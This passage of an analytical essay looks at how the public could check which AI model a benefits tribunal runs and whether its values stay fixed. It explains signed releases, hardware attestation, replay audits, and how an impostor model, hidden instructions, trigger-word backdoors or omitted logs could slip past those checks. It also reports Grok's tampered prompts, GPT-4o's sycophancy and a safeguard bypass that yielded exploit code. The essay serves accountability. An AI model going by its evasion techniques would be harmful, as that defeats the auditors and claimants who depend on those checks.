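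Signed releases allow a model to be lawfully replaced, whereas a fingerprint printed in the act would match only the original version. The body entitled to choose the version signs that version's fingerprint with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If that body also signs the instructions and settings, the signature covers the whole deployed system. But a valid signature shows only that somebody used the key. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in network software made by the American company SolarWinds. The company had signed the infected updates with its own valid key, and thousands of customers installed them. A public model would be safer if parliament, a court and the agency each had to sign, because an attacker would need to deceive all three. Even then, the signatures would not show citizens which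 model is answering them.

Hardware attestation is meant to show that the agency is running the approved model. Some server and graphics processors have a secret key built in by the manufacturer. When the machine starts, it fingerprints the software it loads and signs a report, which an auditor can compare with the approved fingerprints. The machine also encrypts its memory to stop the agency's own administrators from tampering with the program while it runs. The approved software has to check the model's weights and standing instructions before loading them, since otherwise the report covers only the program around the model. The machine should also sign each ruling with a key that never leaves it. Otherwise the agency could show inspectors a machine running the approved model and issue its rulings from another. The encryption usually slows a large model only a little.

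Auditors who rely on attestation have to trust the manufacturer and the chip. In 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from a server, in some cases the keys that sign attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, so the agency's own staff could carry it out but a remote attacker could not.

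Cryptographers are trying to remove the need to trust anybody's hardware. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the company running a model produces a mathematical proof of its computation, and the guarantee is meant to hold even if the company is malicious and holds every key. But at the default settings, the company could substitute just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer checking whether the company has quietly switched to a cheaper model. A tribunal would need far stricter settings, because changing one token may be enough to turn "allowed" into "refused" in a ruling.

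### Judging a model by its answers

People outside the agency may have only its rulings as evidence of which model it uses. Commercial customers are already in this position when they pay for a particular model and cannot see what the seller runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, which found that a third of the services claiming to offer a Llama model deviated from the published weights. Its own test asks a model many one-token questions. Models are bad at choosing at random and pick some numbers more often than others, so the pattern of answers helps identify the model. The test costs very little, but it may not help much in detecting a fork, because light retraining on benefit appeals could leave that pattern unchanged.

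*API-TAIL* (2026) examines a more realistic form of cheating, in which the seller uses the wrong model for only some requests. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Ordinary changes, such as adjusting a setting to make answers more varied, shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces some answers that look odd at every setting. When the substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 experimental settings. It raised false alarms no more than 6.9 per cent of the time on 26 honest services.

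Those are good results for a test that uses only text, but they would not be enough for a tribunal. If the false-alarm rate were at its upper limit, a monthly test would wrongly flag an honest agency at least once in more than half of all years. The impostor might also alter far fewer than 10 per cent of rulings. More seriously, the test is designed to ignore the effects of a provider's default instructions, on the grounds that they are a legitimate choice. That is fair to a business, but in the benefits example auditors need to find a hidden line telling the model to treat missed appointments strictly.

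Recognising a retrained copy is a slightly different task, and the closest evidence comes from models that generate images. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that has retrained an open model to produce illegal images and claims to be running the original. The test compares a statistical property of several images from the service with the original's. It ranked all five retrained copies it was tried on as more suspicious than the unaltered original. It did worse at telling the original's whole family from unrelated models, scoring 0.855 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

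The auditor in that experiment knew what kind of image to ask for, because examples of the suspicious output had prompted the investigation. In the benefits example, a charity might notice that people who missed appointments had started to lose, and test those cases first. Cheung and colleagues also assume that the culprit retrains the model in the standard way and doesn't try to hide it. An impostor built from published weights is easier to hide, since the burglar can run the auditors' published tests on it at home and adjust it until it passes. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on behaviour or style are often not very robust against realistic substitution, and that many stronger methods need access that commercial services don't give. Parliament can require a public agency to give that access.

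### Replaying 300 appeals

With access to the agency's records, auditors can rerun past appeals on the official file and see whether the rulings match. Suppose the impostor alters 1 per cent of decisions. Each appeal that the auditors pick at random then has a 99 per cent chance of looking right, so the chance that 300 of them all look right is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The auditors would miss the impostor about 5 per cent of the time. If the agency decides 100,000 appeals a year, altering 1 per cent of them affects 1,000 people, and replaying 300 takes a tiny fraction of the computing the agency already does. The chance that two audits of this size both miss the impostor is about 0.24 per cent. By the second monthly audit, though, the impostor might have altered more than 160 decisions, so the audits limit the harm but don't prevent it.

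The chance of catching an impostor depends heavily on how many decisions it changes. If it changes one in a thousand, auditors who replay 300 decisions will miss it 74 per cent of the time, and they need about 3,000 replays to bring that back to 5 per cent. They can improve their odds by sampling groups separately. An impostor that refuses everyone with a rare illness changes few decisions overall, but a handful of replays from that group would expose it.

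The calculation also assumes that the log is complete. If the burglar omits half of the altered rulings, the chance of missing the impostor rises from 5 to 22 per cent, and if he omits all of them, the audit cannot detect the impostor. The offices that pay benefits have their own record of whose payments stopped, so auditors could compare it with the log and also ask a sample of claimants for their letters. The agency should publish a fingerprint of the log every day, before anyone knows which appeals the auditors will draw, so that any later change to those cases would be detectable.

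The other assumption is that the official version always gives the same ruling on the same appeal. Language models often choose among likely words at random, and even without that randomness, rounding differences between machines can change a result. Beckmann and Butlin think this variation is plausibly too small to alter what a model represents as it rereads a text, but the ruling in a close case might still change. Suppose harmless variation changes 2 per cent of rulings. Auditors would then expect six mismatches in 300 replays from an honest agency and about nine from the impostor. If they raised the alarm only at eleven or more mismatches, to keep false alarms to about 4 per cent, they would miss the impostor about 70 per cent of the time. They would need roughly 2,700 replays to bring both error rates down to 5 per cent.

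Comparing the full text of a ruling is better than comparing only the outcome. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier runs each question and answer through a trusted copy of the model and scores every token, looking for differences that harmless numerical noise would not explain. A ruling of several hundred tokens then gives several hundred measurements instead of one. The agency can also reduce the variation by fixing and recording the random choices made in generating each ruling.

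Even a perfect replay can miss hidden instructions. If auditors copy the standing instructions from the agency's log, they copy the unauthorised sentence too, and every ruling matches. They have to use the instructions that parliament approved instead. The same goes for any database the model consults, since a false entry saying that a claimant had savings would produce the same wrong refusal twice.

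A replay that uses the approved instructions can find interference that leaves no mark on the weights or the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which an open model, Qwen 3 32B, had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They edited only the intermediate results that the model had stored while giving its earlier answers. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model described itself as a ghost every time, and the edited one described itself as a language model every time. The experiment was small and preliminary, but somebody who controlled the agency's servers could in principle shift rulings in the same way. A replay rebuilds the intermediate results from the text, so its ruling would probably not match the altered one.

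### The right file with the wrong values

A clean audit shows that the rulings came from the official file, but not that the file has the values the assembly chose. The developers may have trained the model badly, or someone may have tampered with it before parliament approved it, and in either case every fingerprint, signature and replay would still be in order. Huang and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with the model they trained on the public's constitution.

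The assembly could test the file before parliament names it. Each of the 500 members might write two imaginary appeals and record how the principles should decide them before seeing the model's answers. If the model matched the members' answers on 950 of the 1,000 appeals, they could look at the other 50 and decide whether the model or the principles were at fault. This would come much closer to checking the mandate than a survey about the principles would. But the test could still miss a file that behaves well until a particular phrase appears. Beckmann and Butlin mention fine-tuned models that switch to a malicious character at a trigger word, and a thousand ordinary appeals would be unlikely to contain one.

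Full openness would help with accidental errors, because outsiders could repeat just the last stage of training, which instills the principles, and compare the new model's rulings with the original's. The model files wouldn't be identical, but large differences in the rulings would need explaining.

Published weights let attackers practise on their own copy of the model, but they also mean that the woman who lost her benefit doesn't have to wait for an official audit. A charity with her file, the weights and the approved instructions could rent machines by the hour and rerun her appeal without anyone's permission. If the agency kept the weights secret, she would have to rely on auditors the government had given access. Either way, she would need a complete copy of the input the model received when it decided her case, and only the agency can give her that.

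## Do trained values last longer in closed models than in open ones?

A test before appointment can show that the official version has the values the citizens' assembly chose, but those values also have to last. Retraining a copy of an open model leaves the original unchanged, although critics of forkable models expect values to last longer when secret weights stop outsiders from retraining copies. The woman who missed her medical assessment loses out only if the version that decides appeals changes, and its operator can change that version whether or not the weights are public. Researchers have evidence on how easily people can shift a model's values and how often companies shift the behaviour of models they run.

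### A Chinese model with its censorship trained out

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values". According to eWeek, R1 either refused questions on many subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive or followed a pro-Chinese line. In February the American search company Perplexity published a retrained copy, which it named R1 1776 to signal a commitment to freedom of information.

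Human experts working with Perplexity listed about 300 topics that China censors. The team gathered 40,000 prompts on those topics, produced factual answers that imitated R1's style of reasoning, and fine-tuned R1 on them. Human and AI judges then assessed the retrained model on 1,000 varied prompts. R1 had censored about 85 per cent of sensitive questions. The judges found no censorship in the retrained model's answers, the same result as for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored about 5 per cent. The retrained model's scores on language and mathematics tests barely changed. The biggest difference was on competition mathematics problems, where it scored 79.8 per cent against R1's 81.0.

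Perplexity chose the prompts and judges for its own test, so an outside test is stronger evidence. *R1dacted* (2025) gave Perplexity's model 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and also found no censored answers. But two AI judges rated only about 40 per cent of the answers factually accurate, although Perplexity's *R1 1776* page describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". That figure may understate the model's accuracy, because AI judges make mistakes about contested events and the test used only questions that R1 had avoided, but training a model to answer is evidently easier than training it to answer correctly.

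The new values were also less stable than Perplexity's test suggested. Many people compress large models, storing each weight less precisely, so that they fit on cheaper machines. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that compression alone significantly changed the behaviour of Perplexity's model, R1 1776, and warned that it can alter which topics a model censors. Perplexity's page for the model lists 12 compressed versions and 11 fine-tunes that other people have made from it.

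A company with different political commitments reversed a leading model's behaviour on hundreds of topics in about a month, without needing DeepSeek's consent. Critics of forkable models can fairly cite this, but DeepSeek's original weights did not change, and anyone who preferred them could keep using them.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Fine-tuning can also change a model's political leaning, which is less visible than censorship and closer to what an assembly would care about. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three open models to take positions ranging from progressive left to conservative right. The training tasks included ranking political statements, filling gaps in party manifestos and interpreting bills before the US Congress. Fine-tuning brought the models much closer to the intended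 positions, and stating the position in the prompt added little.

The training material in that experiment was openly political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested what happens when the material is not openly political, or covers only one subject. They used GPT-4.1, a closed model that OpenAI lets paying customers fine-tune. They wrote 200 questions about economics and sets of dry, academic, defensible answers that leaned right, leaned left or were balanced. They trained a copy of the model on each set, then asked the copies about subjects not covered in the training, such as criminal justice, the environment and holidays. An AI judge scored the political lean of the replies.

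The copies moved in the direction of their economics training on most subjects. On the judge's scale, one copy shifted an average of 0.19 to the right and the other 0.17 to the left, while answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed. The right-trained models also preferred to turn right when asked about a fork in the road. When asked open questions about its views of particular social groups, the right-leaning economics copy gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time. A copy trained on 100 conversational answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative country fan, did so 51 per cent of the time, while the unmodified GPT-4.1 never did.

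Nearly all the copies solved school mathematics problems about as well as before, so an operator who tested only the model's abilities would have noticed none of this.

The results that matter most for a public agency come from ordinary training data. Fifty answers about workplace matters such as hiring and performance reviews, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, shifted the model left about 90 per cent as far as the left-leaning economics data did. Sixty-two business questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced about three quarters of the corresponding economics shift in either direction. Tone also had an effect of its own. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the style of a wellness magazine, keeping the content the same. In the copy trained on the rewritten answers, the score for pushing back when users described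 dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

If the tribunal agency fine-tuned the official version on a few hundred letters to make its rulings sound kinder, then on this evidence its treatment of missed appointments might also change, although nobody had decided that it should. As a precaution, the agency could first put some of the training examples into the model's instructions. Graham and colleagues found that doing this with five examples, without any training, gave a fair indication of the direction in which fine-tuning would push the model, but it understated the size of the shift and sometimes missed one altogether.

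Other checks gave smaller effects. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Google's open model Gemma 3, the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an established set of opinion-survey questions, scored without an AI judge, GPT-4.1's score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 in the right-leaning copy and to 0.07 in the left-leaning copy. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data halved the leftward shift, and the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten subject areas. The AI judge may also have been politically biased, and the researchers did not test reasoning models. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The comparison also does not show that open models hold their values better, because Gemma 3 differed from GPT-4.1 in more than the availability of its weights.

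A model's values depend on the training method as well as the data. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as abortion, climate change and elections during training on people's preferences between answers. Stances on one topic could shift several times as far under one standard method as under another. A successor trained on the assembly's unaltered principles could therefore end up with different values because its engineers had adopted a newer technique.

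### Drift in the models people share

Most people who publish a fine-tuned model want it to write better code or call other software more reliably, and aren't interested in its values. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) measured how such fine-tuning affects a model's safety training. They compared publicly shared derivatives of two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, with the developer's finished version of each model on 15 public tests.

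In the Llama family, the average loss on resisting harmful requests was 4.9 points. That average includes Meta's raw model from before instruction training, so its score does not reflect drift. Without it, the average loss across the remaining seven derivatives is about 3.1 points. Six of these scored lower than Meta's instruction-trained version, one of them by 14 points, and the seventh scored 6 points higher. The Qwen family showed no average loss on this measure. Its derivatives got worse mainly by refusing harmless requests more often.

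The sample is small and not random. Han and Takahashi favoured models with good documentation and deliberately included some whose makers had intentionally weakened their safeguards. Their tests also measure willingness to help with harmful requests, which is quite different from a view about who deserves a disability benefit. Still, it is relevant to benefits advice that derivatives of one model drifted in opposite directions. A charity that adapts the official version to advise claimants would have to compare its copy's predictions with actual rulings to find out whether the copy has become more lenient or stricter.

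### Can developers make values hard to change?

People can train the safeguards out of an open model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is possible for any such model with enough effort, so protections can only make it take more work. The paper lists 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracing which models descend from which. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by an international group of researchers, also calls the available techniques for open-weight models immature.

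The most encouraging result comes from filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing biology text that might help somebody make a weapon. Their simplest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A more careful filter sent flagged documents to a small program that judged their subject. All the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

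The researchers then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. They did just as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it along with the question. The 300 million tokens were also only about one part in 1,800 of the 550 billion on which each model had been trained, so the experiment leaves open what a well-funded organisation could do.

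We can't expect trained values to last as well as the gaps in knowledge that filtering leaves. Filtering training data works because nobody can extract a fact from a model that never learned it, and teaching a model a whole field of science takes a great deal of text. But a model that decides appeals has to understand the rules it is trained to reject. To apply the principle that a missed appointment is never sufficient reason to stop a payment, it must understand the stricter rule that the principle excludes, which fits in one sentence. Someone who wants the stricter rule only has to make the model prefer an option it already understands.

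The research fits this explanation. Jain and others, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. The almost unchanged test scores of R1 1776 are consistent with this. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out entire scientific or engineering fields can produce lasting safeguards, but filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe emerging evidence suggesting that filtering is better at preventing help with weapons than at preventing offensive text.

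A technique that made a model's values permanent would also cause problems for a democracy. The charity could no longer build a corrected version to show that the agency's mistakes were avoidable. If a new assembly changed the principles, the agency could not train a successor from the published file. It would need an earlier, unprotected copy, and whoever kept that copy would have a lot of influence over the next mandate.

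### Changes that users of closed models never saw coming

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted.

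Less than two months later it happened again, this time by accident. An update on the night of 7 July brought back old instructions, including a line that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The chatbot praised Hitler in its posts and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty update was live for 16 hours, according to the company's apology, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). By then xAI had published Grok's instructions, but the old ones came in through another part of the software.

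On xAI's account, neither incident involved retraining. Someone edited text, and overnight a service used by millions of people began giving answers with different politics. An agency that runs an open-weight model could change its own service in the same way, so such changes don't depend on keeping the weights secret. People noticed the Grok incidents within hours because the answers were bizarre. If the tribunal agency's model began to treat missed appointments a little more strictly, the change would be harder to notice because the letters would still look reasonable.

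Owners of closed models also change the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version within days. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have released a better one but could not have withdrawn the copies. The owner of a closed model can make it worse without users seeing the change, but can also repair it for everyone at once.

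To learn how often ordinary changes happen, researchers have to ask a model the same questions repeatedly, because scandals are a poor guide. Two teams have done this.

- *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. Some models' answers changed in sudden steps, and others varied irregularly. The study measured how similar the texts were, so it can show that answers changed without showing whether they became more favourable to either party.
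- *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) built a system that uses more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages about social issues to test what models refuse to discuss. Refusals changed over time, often under policies that the companies had not disclosed.

Even careful monitoring can miss a change in a model's behavior if it tracks the wrong measure. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants, using scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's assistant agreed with whoever was asking, while Google's refused to take a position with anyone. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. A single score for political bias would have missed this change in the treatment of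 liberal users. A successor model could likewise refuse the same share of appeals as its predecessor while refusing different people. Researchers can no longer query Grok 3, so they cannot test new theories about what changed.

Customers can retrain some closed models too. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the risks of fine-tuning extend to any model whose owner lets outsiders fine-tune it, and Graham and colleagues produced their strongest effects by fine-tuning a closed model whose owner allowed it. The owner still keeps the altered copies on its own servers, where it can inspect or delete them. A government that ran its own model for deciding appeals would have no reason to let outsiders fine-tune it.

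Some companies offer a partial remedy by selling access to a dated version that they promise not to change. Graham and colleagues, for example, used the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025, and they warn that anyone who wants to repeat their work depends on OpenAI keeping that version available. Customers then have the company's word that nothing has changed, which is much better than nothing. A government department's word might be enough for some claimants.

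### What each form of release keeps constant

A published weights file does not change. If parliament publishes the official version of a model this year, a claimant's lawyer can run the same weights in ten years, and the ministry cannot revise them retrospectively. The agency may still change the service by compressing the model, editing its instructions or replacing it, but anyone can measure those changes against the published file, using the checks that auditors and charities can run on it.

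A drawback of open release is that the official version wouldn't stay the only one. The regional government could make its own stricter version within weeks, as Perplexity made its own version of R1, and no available technique would prevent this. Parliament also couldn't fully recall a faulty version, because it could replace the one in the tribunal but not the copies other people hold.

When a model is closed, outsiders can't build a rival from the official weights, and the owner can withdraw a faulty version. But citizens lose the ability to tell whether the model's values have stayed the same. Evidence from commercial chatbots suggests that values often change, although companies that compete for customers have more reason to change them than a tribunal agency would.

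The prediction that values last longer in closed models has little support, because fine-tuning shifts both kinds of model and an operator can rewrite the instructions of either. Keeping a model closed changes who can make these changes and how many people can notice them. This weakens the critics' argument about constancy, but not their argument about rival claimants.

Neither closed nor open release makes anyone answerable for changes to a model. xAI chose to explain what had happened to Grok, and it did not identify who made the change beyond calling it "unauthorized". Nobody has to explain a fork on a stranger's computer. A duty to explain would have to come from the designating law, whether the weights are secret or public.

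A government could also combine some advantages of closed and open models. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer first gives limited access to a model and later publishes its weights. The tribunal agency could run the official version as a closed service for a trial year while human adjudicators rechecked its decisions, then publish the weights once it had corrected the worst errors. During that year, it could deposit a copy with a court. A claimant who lost in November for a reason that had not counted in March could then ask a judge to have the March version decide her case again.

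## Does releasing weights spread power?

If parliament published the official version of the model that decides her benefit claims, every citizen could have a copy. How much power that gives her depends on what she can do with it. Building such a model takes a great deal of money and skill, while running or altering the published one takes much less. Publication may therefore let thousands of people run or alter the model while only a handful of companies can build one. People who defend open weights as a protection against concentrated power tend to treat these abilities as one.

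### Who makes the models that people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the complete download records of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, from June 2020, when the site began counting, to August 2025. Four of the nine researchers work for the company. The team counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which gave them 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Because some software downloads old models automatically, for instance when running tests, for most comparisons they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

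Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, thousands of people published small add-ons that adapted it to a particular artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20 per cent to more than half. Companies' share fell from 69 per cent in the years up to 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while independent users' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

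In 2025, Chinese developers took 17.1 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old and American developers took 15.8 per cent, the first time that China had led. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 14 per cent.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares $s_i$:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

On a concentration scale from 0 to 1, a market scores about 0.12 if three developers hold 20 per cent each and thousands of tiny rivals share the rest. If one developer holds 60 per cent instead, the score is about 0.36, although the leaders' combined share is the same. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration had fallen sharply among models, developers and countries, then began to rise again in 2025. They suggest a cycle in which a new technology lets newcomers in and downloads then concentrate around new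 leaders.

This is good evidence that many more people now alter and republish models, but weaker evidence about who builds them. A download of a compressed Chinese model could count for the volunteer who compressed it or for the original developer. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 passes half even when the researchers credit the original developer. But they traced the origins of only the 2,875 most popular models, so some copies probably still count as their publishers' own work. A group called lmstudio-community ranks first among developers for the latest year, with 16.4 per cent, though it mostly repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers.

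Power also depends on the kind of model. Only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text, which a model must do to decide appeals. Someone who publishes a popular add-on for drawing faces has a large share of downloads but little power over anyone.

People also get less of what they would need to build a model themselves. Models with available training data made up 79 per cent of downloads in the years up to 2022, and about 39 per cent by 2025.

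### Who runs the models, and who gets paid

One download may serve a hobbyist for an afternoon or a cloud company's customers for a year, so payments are a useful check on the download figures. Closed models have a much bigger lead when measured by payments.

OpenRouter is a service for sending requests to many companies' models. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue tracked its traffic from May to September 2025, according to MIT's Sloan business school. Closed models handled close to 80 per cent of the tokens and earned nearly 96 per cent of the revenue. OpenRouter accounts for only about 1 per cent of the world's spending on running models, but Nagle thinks its users are more willing than most to try open models, so the closed share elsewhere was probably higher. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures because its users and selection of models are too unusual.

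In some places, use shifted quickly toward open-weight models in 2026. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to AI models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29 per cent of the gateway's tokens in June, up from 11 per cent in April, but less than 4 per cent of spending. In July they accounted for 36 per cent of tokens and nearly 9 per cent of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. By 22 August their share of tokens had reached a record 62 per cent, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) says it averaged about half over two months. That average is hard to reconcile with Vercel's July figure, so the two companies may count tokens differently.

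These are one vendor's customers. Ramp, which tracks what American businesses spend, has a broader sample. Among those that paid for any AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, as Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. The investor Tunguz also finds that open models handle only a fraction of the world's AI use, although developers are increasingly willing to send them real work.

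Open models account for a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue, which means they are cheap for buyers. It doesn't mean that buyers run the models themselves. A company that uses DeepSeek through a gateway sends its text to somebody else's servers, just as it would with a closed model. But it gains a choice of hosts, because several can offer exactly the same weights, and a customer unhappy with one can move to another without changing models.

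### Four months behind

Releasing weights spreads only the models that developers choose to release, and the best open models are somewhat worse than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capability index. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

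The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half, so four months would be closer to eight. The post also notes that testers often reach open models through outside hosts that may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap since DeepSeek's R1 at three to seven months. It warns that such indexes test every model in the same simple setting, without the specialised tools people normally use for jobs such as programming.

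How much a lag of four or eight months matters depends on the use. A charity that checks refusals of disability benefit loses almost nothing by using a model that is a few months old. A court or opposition party that feared a plot by people with the best model for hacking or persuasion would be worse off, since even a short lead could be enough for the plot to succeed. Open weights therefore protect better against everyday abuses than against a sudden seizure of power.

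### The machines that the largest models need

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as Tunguz notes. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 5.6 terabytes, 40 times the size of the larger Apertus model. Engineers can compress it to half a byte per weight, or 1.4 terabytes, with some loss of quality. A server with eight of the large graphics processors that data centres now buy has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the compressed model, and costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most models of this size use only some of their weights for each token. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. Using fewer weights makes these models faster to run, but the machine still has to keep the whole file where it can quickly read any part.

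Ordinary users mostly download small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, which is small enough to fit on a phone. They conclude that a minority of well-equipped users has moved to very large models, while most people still use models of roughly the same size as before.

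A public body can do a lot with one large server. If the tribunal agency decided 100,000 appeals a year and each took 10,000 tokens to read and answer, the model would have to process a billion tokens a year. At 1,000 tokens a second, a modest speed for a machine that handles many requests at once, that would take about 12 days. A regional government could afford such a server, and a charity could rent one for the few hours it needs to test a batch of refusals. The charity may have to wait, since Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of machines.

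Building a model takes far more computing power than running one. The European Union treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as carrying systemic risk, and one server of the same kind would take decades to perform that many.

Altering a model falls in between. Perplexity retrained R1 in about a month, and people with much less money can train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone. Changing the weights of the largest models, though, requires a machine that can hold them. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, share Tan and colleagues' concern about who can supply the computing power. They also argue that a model's creators still decide which values it starts with, through their choice of training data and alignment methods. Users can undo those choices, but most run what the developer published.

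Open weights do little to spread the ability to build models, though a start-up can begin from someone else's finished model. They let nearly everyone with a computer run small models, and let governments, universities and companies run the largest. People with some engineering skill can also alter the models. Most claimants gain only if a charity or a lawyer uses these abilities for them.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

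A closed model provided some of the best evidence for open weights as insurance. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they lived abroad or in the United States.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

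The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. In the company's own tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's account, and the company has an interest in playing the problem down.

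Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and blocks harmless requests more often than before. The government let some American organisations back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

Customers could not keep Fable running in the meantime because none had its weights, so they could do little except use something else. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The National Law Review article advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models and either disable it or connect it to another model. It also advised them to check for software that switched to the newest model automatically, since it might be using Fable without anyone having chosen to.

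If a tribunal agency outside the United States had been using Fable to decide 100,000 appeals a year, about 5,200 would have arrived during the suspension. The agency could have switched to Opus 4.8, but if the law had named Fable as the official version, Opus 4.8's rulings would have had no force. With published weights on its own machines, the agency would have kept deciding appeals throughout the suspension.

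The same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and said that this kind of oversight should not become the norm, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anyone outside the United States who relies on the best closed models depends on decisions by American officials. Schlag's argument for building Apertus, that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, looks stronger after June 2026.

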